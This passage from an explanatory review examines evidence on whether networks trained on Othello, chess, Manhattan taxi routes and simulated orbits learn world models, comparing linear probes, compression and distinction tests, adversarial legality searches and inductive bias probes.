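*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

where *z*ₜ is the list of activations at move *t*. Illegal moves tended to produce unusually short steps. The detector had an AUROC of 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when they first converted the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. At the chosen threshold, it still flagged 37% of legal moves in the main test. Whether Othello-GPT uses any of this information remains untested.

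Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games from its own predictions, and 885 contained no illegal moves. Their 7.1% figure for illegal moves at move 58 is a running total over the game, not the risk at that one move.

### Which definitions allow local rules?

In their original paper, Li and colleagues contrasted memorised "surface statistics" with representations of the process that generates the games. A collection of local rules fits neither description well, because it can handle games the network has never encountered but need not resemble the rules a person would write down.

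Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows a collection of local rules, because it places no limit on how the network computes its activations. Even a table listing the board for every possible sequence of moves would qualify, provided that later layers used the board to predict moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow "local" world models, which work for only some states of the world. Chawla and colleagues similarly require only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state.

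A definition that includes rules is more demanding, but it doesn't have to exclude local rules. A network doesn't have to store the flipping rule in one place. If many small rules together produce the right board after every move, they encode how the board changes. Mitchell's preferred kind of model must also be abstract and easy to use for new questions.

| Definition | Can local rules qualify? | What it implies for rare positions |
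| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded state only | Yes, if a simple probe can read the state | Nothing beyond the range of states it covers |
| State and rules of change | Yes, if together they give the right next state | The next state should still be right |
| Abstract model | No, unless they form a more general structure | The model should also help with new questions |

Rare positions are the best place to test whether a network uses local rules, but a rare board can consist of common patterns. Li and colleagues' edited network made few mistakes on boards that no game could reach. Neurons that detect local patterns could explain this, because a familiar line of discs still makes a move legal when the rest of the board is impossible. Unusual combinations of flips, such as long lines or several lines at once, would be harder for local rules to handle.

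*MetaOthello* gives an example of an encoding that deteriorates in rare cases. In another variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear and a move only has to touch one of the player's own discs. Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 of 20 million random DelFlank games to also be legal in standard Othello at move 5, but only about 19 at move 10. On sequences that were legal in both games, a layer-5 probe was only 67% accurate for the DelFlank board, compared with 99% for the standard board. A more accurate DelFlank encoding would have done little to improve the network's predictions on these sequences, since a long sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from standard Othello. Still, the network's encoding of DelFlank did not extend to every sequence that DelFlank's rules allow.

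Average accuracy can hide such failures. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a board probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. Those errors could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of position. Researchers could group positions by how rare their latest flips are and compare the probe's accuracy across groups. They could also compare its accuracy on each game and on the game's mirror image across a diagonal, which is equally legal. An exact algorithm should do equally well on both, while rules that the network learned separately for each part of the board might not.

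## Do models with accurate probes behave as if they had the world model?

Researchers can also look for failures in rare positions by studying the network's predictions over long sequences rather than its activations. A network that relies on an accurate world model should make the same predictions after any sequence that leads to the same state, and its predictions should stay legal after an unusual step. Several networks with accurate probes fail such tests.

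### Why legal next moves prove little

The original evidence about Othello-GPT's behaviour was that its top prediction was almost always a legal move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented game to show why this is a weak test. In this game, cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into the seven columns of a grid until it is full. Any column with room is a legal choice.

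Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every move. Its predictions contain no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

In all of these states, any move the model predicts is legal.

Vafa and colleagues treat such games as deterministic finite automata, each with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. They define a network as having recovered the world model if the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. This definition concerns only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require any particular encoding of the state. They prove that a network meets it if and only if the network allows every legal next move and no illegal one. A network can predict next moves almost perfectly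 and still fall very far short of the definition, as the 1/7 model does.

A better test follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, every next move is legal on both, the shortest continuation that separates them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves don't separate them.

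### Same state, same future

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both compare two histories, *s*₁ and *s*₂, by checking which continuations the network accepts after each. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as two orders of moves that produce the same board. The network should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first history and check whether it also accepts them after the second. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of 0, and the average score across pairs is the compression precision.

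The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal after *s*₁ but become illegal after *s*₂ at their very last move, and let A be the set of continuations that the network accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ A| / |B|,

which is the share of real differences that appear in the network's predictions. Distinction precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real. Both tests are necessary, because the 1/7 model passes the compression test perfectly by treating all histories alike, while its distinction recall is 0.

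### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes for real taxi trips, 31 million shortest routes found after randomly changing the distances to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. They trained transformers with 89 million to 1.5 billion weights to predict the next direction, then trained a linear probe on the last layer to identify the current intersection.

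| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks were good at their task. On new trips, the shortest-route network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Yet its predictions at an intersection depended heavily on the route taken to get there. Even the random-walk network, which had a probe accuracy of 99%, failed the compression test half the time. Its compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

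The compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 turns each contain 1,500 turns, so if disagreements were independent, one in about 2,200 turns would be enough to make half of all pairs fail. But if they were independent, checking more continuations would also quickly lower the score. For the shortest-route network, going from 10 to 30 continuations lowered the score only from 0.14 to 0.10, while independent disagreements would have lowered it to about 0.003. That network's disagreements must therefore be concentrated in particular pairs of histories. Vafa and colleagues don't report the same check for the random-walk network.

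They also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from each network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route didn't fit. The random-walk network's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and many that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes so that the same share were faulty, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The control didn't match the number of wrong turns in each faulty route, so it may exaggerate how much worse the network's map was.

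The errors affected the network's routes when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The table shows the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
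| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

A network could have a probe accuracy above 90% and still fail to navigate after a few detours. But the random-walk network performed well even when half of its turns were replaced, despite its compression precision of 0.50. Distinction scores were a better guide to performance here than compression scores.

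The detour results don't show whether the shortest-route networks stopped encoding their location correctly or still encoded it but made bad predictions from it. Running the probe on the detoured routes would help to answer this, but the study doesn't report such a test.

### Two versions of Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed, with a compression precision of 0.98, a distinction precision of 0.99 and a distinction recall of 1.00. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, 97% of games stayed legal for the network trained on random games, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games.

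Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were 98% accurate for the first network and 91% for the second, and the second made illegal top predictions far more often. Vafa and colleagues' statement that the two networks performed similarly on earlier measures is therefore only partly true. The old and new tests rank the networks in the same order, but nobody would have guessed from the second network's 91% probe accuracy that its compression score would be zero.

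Vafa and colleagues tested the random-game network on different histories that lead to the same board. To find them, they simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in more than one. Random games diverge quickly, so nearly all of these boards must come from the opening. The network's success therefore shows that it treats different openings alike when they lead to the same board, but the test contains few histories that converge late in the game.

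### Does the threshold decide the result?

The championship network's scores also depend on the probability threshold for counting a move as accepted. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games should give many legal moves a very low probability. With a threshold of 1%, the test treats that low probability as a sign that the network represents the moves as illegal. The same problem affects the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, because most legal turns lead away from the shortest route. This problem can't explain the detour results, though, because the detour test requires only that the network's most probable turn is legal.

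Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds. These are the results for the random-walk network, from a smaller sample than before:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. This holds for the networks trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall never exceeded 0.34. The result for the random-walk network depends more on the threshold. No threshold gives it perfect scores, but with ε at 0.0001 it comes much closer to perfect than the headline figure of 0.50.

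### Forcing errors in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a network would play. They call a network sound if this move is legal after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample shows that a network isn't sound. Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the whole world model, because a sound network doesn't have to allow every legal move.

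Balogh and Jelasity wrote programs that play White against the network and try to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest program picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. They trained 24 transformers, using six collections of games and four training methods, and played 1,000 games against each, starting from openings in its training data. None of the networks was sound.

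The table shows four of the networks. Two learned only to predict moves, while the other two also learned to make the board readable by a linear probe. Probe accuracy covers only squares that are occupied or that the probe predicts are occupied.

| Training games | Also trained on the board? | Probe accuracy | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games with a forced error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
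| 10 million random | No | 88.1% | 99.86% | 97% |
| 10 million random | Yes | 100.0% | 99.85% | 98% |
| 16 million human | No | 91.8% | 99.85% | about 38% |
| 16 million human | Yes | 100.0% | 99.83% | about 35% |

The second row is the most striking. A probe could read the board almost perfectly in ordinary games, yet the program forced an error in nearly every game. The networks trained on human games looked better mainly because the tests began with familiar openings. After 60 random moves, the forced-error rate for the network in the third row rose to 86%.

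Some of these errors are weaker evidence against a world model than others. For both random-game networks in the table, about half of the failures were false predictions that the game was over, and the program forced an illegal move in about 45% of games. Many of the other networks also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data. These networks use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the move sequence. The vectors for later positions were never trained, so failures after move 150 are weak evidence about what the networks learned about chess.

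Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether illegal moves come from an incorrect internal board. If a network relies on the board that the probe decodes, its illegal moves should tend to be legal on that board. They had another program choose moves that maximised the probe's error, then checked the network's illegal replies against the decoded board. For the networks trained on the larger collections, only 2% to 19% of those replies were legal on it.

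They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the networks, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They read the board only from the last layer, where information can remain after earlier layers have used it, and they didn't edit the activations as researchers did with Othello-GPT. They also report that the direction that would most improve the probe is almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next-move prediction. But two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually also almost perpendicular.

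### Testing what a network learns next

A network could represent the state well and still make mistakes when it predicts moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test how a network learns new tasks. They reason that a limited set of examples never determines a single rule, so every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. A network with a world model should generalise in ways that depend on the world's state.

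They call their method an "inductive bias probe", although it isn't a probe in the usual sense, because it changes the network's weights. For Othello, they assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 move sequences with these labels. They do this 100 times with new labels, each time starting from the original network, and compare its predictions for other sequences:

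R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between inputs with different states. Both are rescaled so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. One advantage over ordinary probes is that the scores don't depend on whether the researcher describes discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours", since they are based only on whether two boards are the same.

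Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network, each with and without earlier training on Othello games.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

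They take the trained networks' scores as evidence of a poor inductive bias towards the board. But the untrained transformer is about as good at respecting the state as the trained one and much better at distinguishing between states. It can't have a world model of Othello, because its only exposure to the game is 100 sequences with random labels, so a high score on these measures is not evidence of a world model.

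The untrained transformer probably scores high partly because the same moves in a different order usually lead to the same board. A transformer with random weights probably gives reordered sequences similar activations, so it would tend to give them the same label. Vafa and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by using only ten-move openings that contain the same ten moves. But the test also includes the shorter sequences within each opening, which can contain different moves, so the shortcut still works for many of them.

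A low D-IB doesn't rule out a world model either. Suppose a network encodes all 64 squares perfectly. Two boards that differ by one disc will then have similar activations, and after only 100 examples the network will tend to give them the same label. That would be sensible for most tasks, but the labels here are random, so giving both boards the same label counts as a failure to distinguish between states. This could help explain why D-IB fell after training in all five kinds of network.

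### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board. Earlier training on Othello games helped every kind of network on every question. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on which player had more discs, and from 86% to 97% on which half of the board had more black discs. The trained network had clearly learned something reusable about the board, or at least about the moves.

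The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these questions. It combines the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and gives correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omits their signs. Recomputing them from the published scores for all ten networks gives correlations of the same size, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose ratio is about five times as high as any other, so the data don't validate the measure or support a strong conclusion in either direction.

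### Boards with the same legal moves

The trained networks may generalise from the set of legal moves rather than the full board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and telling such boards apart does little to help a network predict moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The trained transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and the other four kinds of network also scored lower on the first.

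Networks fine-tuned to output the board often got some squares wrong, but the boards they produced still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This was clearest in the Mamba networks, which do not use attention.

The grouping makes sense, but a network that simply gave similar boards similar labels could produce the same pattern, because boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs do. A fairer comparison would use pairs that differ on the same number of squares. The paper also doesn't report these separate scores for untrained networks.

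A linear probe can recover far more than the legal moves from Othello-GPT's activations. But a network can encode the whole board and still generalise mostly from the part that mattered in training.

### Planets without gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study concerns orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and the sun over time. Its predictions of future positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then checked whether it generalised in accordance with Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

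F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. They got a different formula from each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A simple method that predicted forces from the most similar known cases recovered Newton's law every time when it had the true masses and positions.

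The comparison was not entirely fair, because that method had the planet's mass, *m*₂, and the network did not. The network could hardly infer it from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by providing two correct forces for each test system. The missing mass can't explain the poor results for our solar system, where they rescaled the forces for each planet. It also can't explain the results of a follow-up with two bodies of similar mass, where the network's formula was still wrong even though the bodies' movements reveal both masses.

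### Replies to the orbit experiment

Two papers from February 2026 offer different explanations. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the learned vectors and found an R² of only 0.86. They argue that without a good map of space, the network couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces.

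Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, using the coordinates directly. The probes' results depended on how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the orbit and 0.999 for the force. They describe the first network as following Kepler, who fitted ellipses to orbits, and the second as following Newton. The Keplerian network made better predictions over long periods, so accurate prediction alone doesn't favour Newton's law.

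Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original kind of network had learned the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned. In their replication, a linear probe on the frozen network recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network relied on constants such as mass and had discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as distance and speed. Fine-tuning can also hide a network's failure to learn. In a supernova simulation, it produced accurate readings of energy from networks that had not learned to predict the explosion.

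The two papers' replies, that the network lacked a usable map and that it encoded the force, seem to conflict but could both be partly right. Liu and colleagues probed only the vectors for individual bins, and later layers may build a better map from them. The original network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without such a map.

Both replies use linear probes as their main evidence that a network has learned about forces, which brings back the original problem. Internò and colleagues prove an upper limit on a linear probe's error that shrinks as the network's own prediction error falls, for certain kinds of network and quantities that don't vary too sharply. They present this as a justification for linear probes. But if accurate prediction is enough to make a quantity decodable, decoding it adds little evidence about how the network makes its predictions. For orbits and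 short time steps, the reason is simple:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *x* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Acceleration is therefore a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. If a network's activations contain all three, a linear probe can recover the acceleration, even if the network found the next position by fitting an ellipse. This doesn't explain how Liu and colleagues' probes recovered the size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions, but it makes the probes for its horizontal and vertical components much less informative.

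Poor results after fine-tuning show only that a network didn't reuse a state under that particular training procedure; the network may still have encoded it. How much this matters depends on the definition of a world model. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a news article about the study, quotes a researcher who thinks a system would need a world model that can "adapt to any possible task". By that standard, a network that doesn't reuse the state falls short. If the claim is that a network encodes the state and relies on it in its original task, performance on new tasks is only indirect evidence.

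### From small networks to large language models

Nearly all of these results come from small networks trained on a single domain. Such networks are useful because researchers know the true state exactly and can generate unlimited tests. The results show that a model can behave incoherently even when probes on it are accurate, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

The tests on language models are much smaller. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models logic puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution, but its compression precision was only 0.21, because it often gave different verdicts on the same new statement after two equivalent sets of clues. For their 2025 orbit study, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them,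 then asked for the size of the force at the other times. Most predictions were poor.

The prompt never said the numbers were forces. Models of that generation could state Newton's law when asked, so the result suggests they didn't recognise where it applied or couldn't carry out the calculation. Neither experiment used a probe or tested a model from 2026.

### Why the tests disagree

The same kind of network can pass some of these tests and fail others. Linear probes are nearly perfect on transformers trained on random Othello games, and such transformers pass the compression and distinction tests, but they score worse than an untrained transformer on D-IB. Perfect probe accuracy requires the activations to contain the state in a form that the probe can read. Compression requires the network to make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same state. Neither condition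 implies the other. If the activations contained both the board and the order of the moves, and later layers used both, the probe would be perfect but the network would fail the compression test. Conversely, the 1/7 model of Connect-4 passes the compression test without any record of the board.

The inductive bias probe also depends on how easily training finds the state among everything else in the activations. An ordinary probe may learn from thousands of correctly labelled boards, but fine-tuning on 100 examples is more likely to pick up whichever features account for most of the variation in the activations. The board may account for little of that variation even if a linear probe can decode it perfectly.

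The tests also differ in which inputs they use and how they count errors. A probe score is usually an average over ordinary inputs and, for a board, over squares. The compression test fails a pair of histories after one disagreement, and the chess programs search for the worst case. A network that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would score very well on an average but very badly in a worst-case search.
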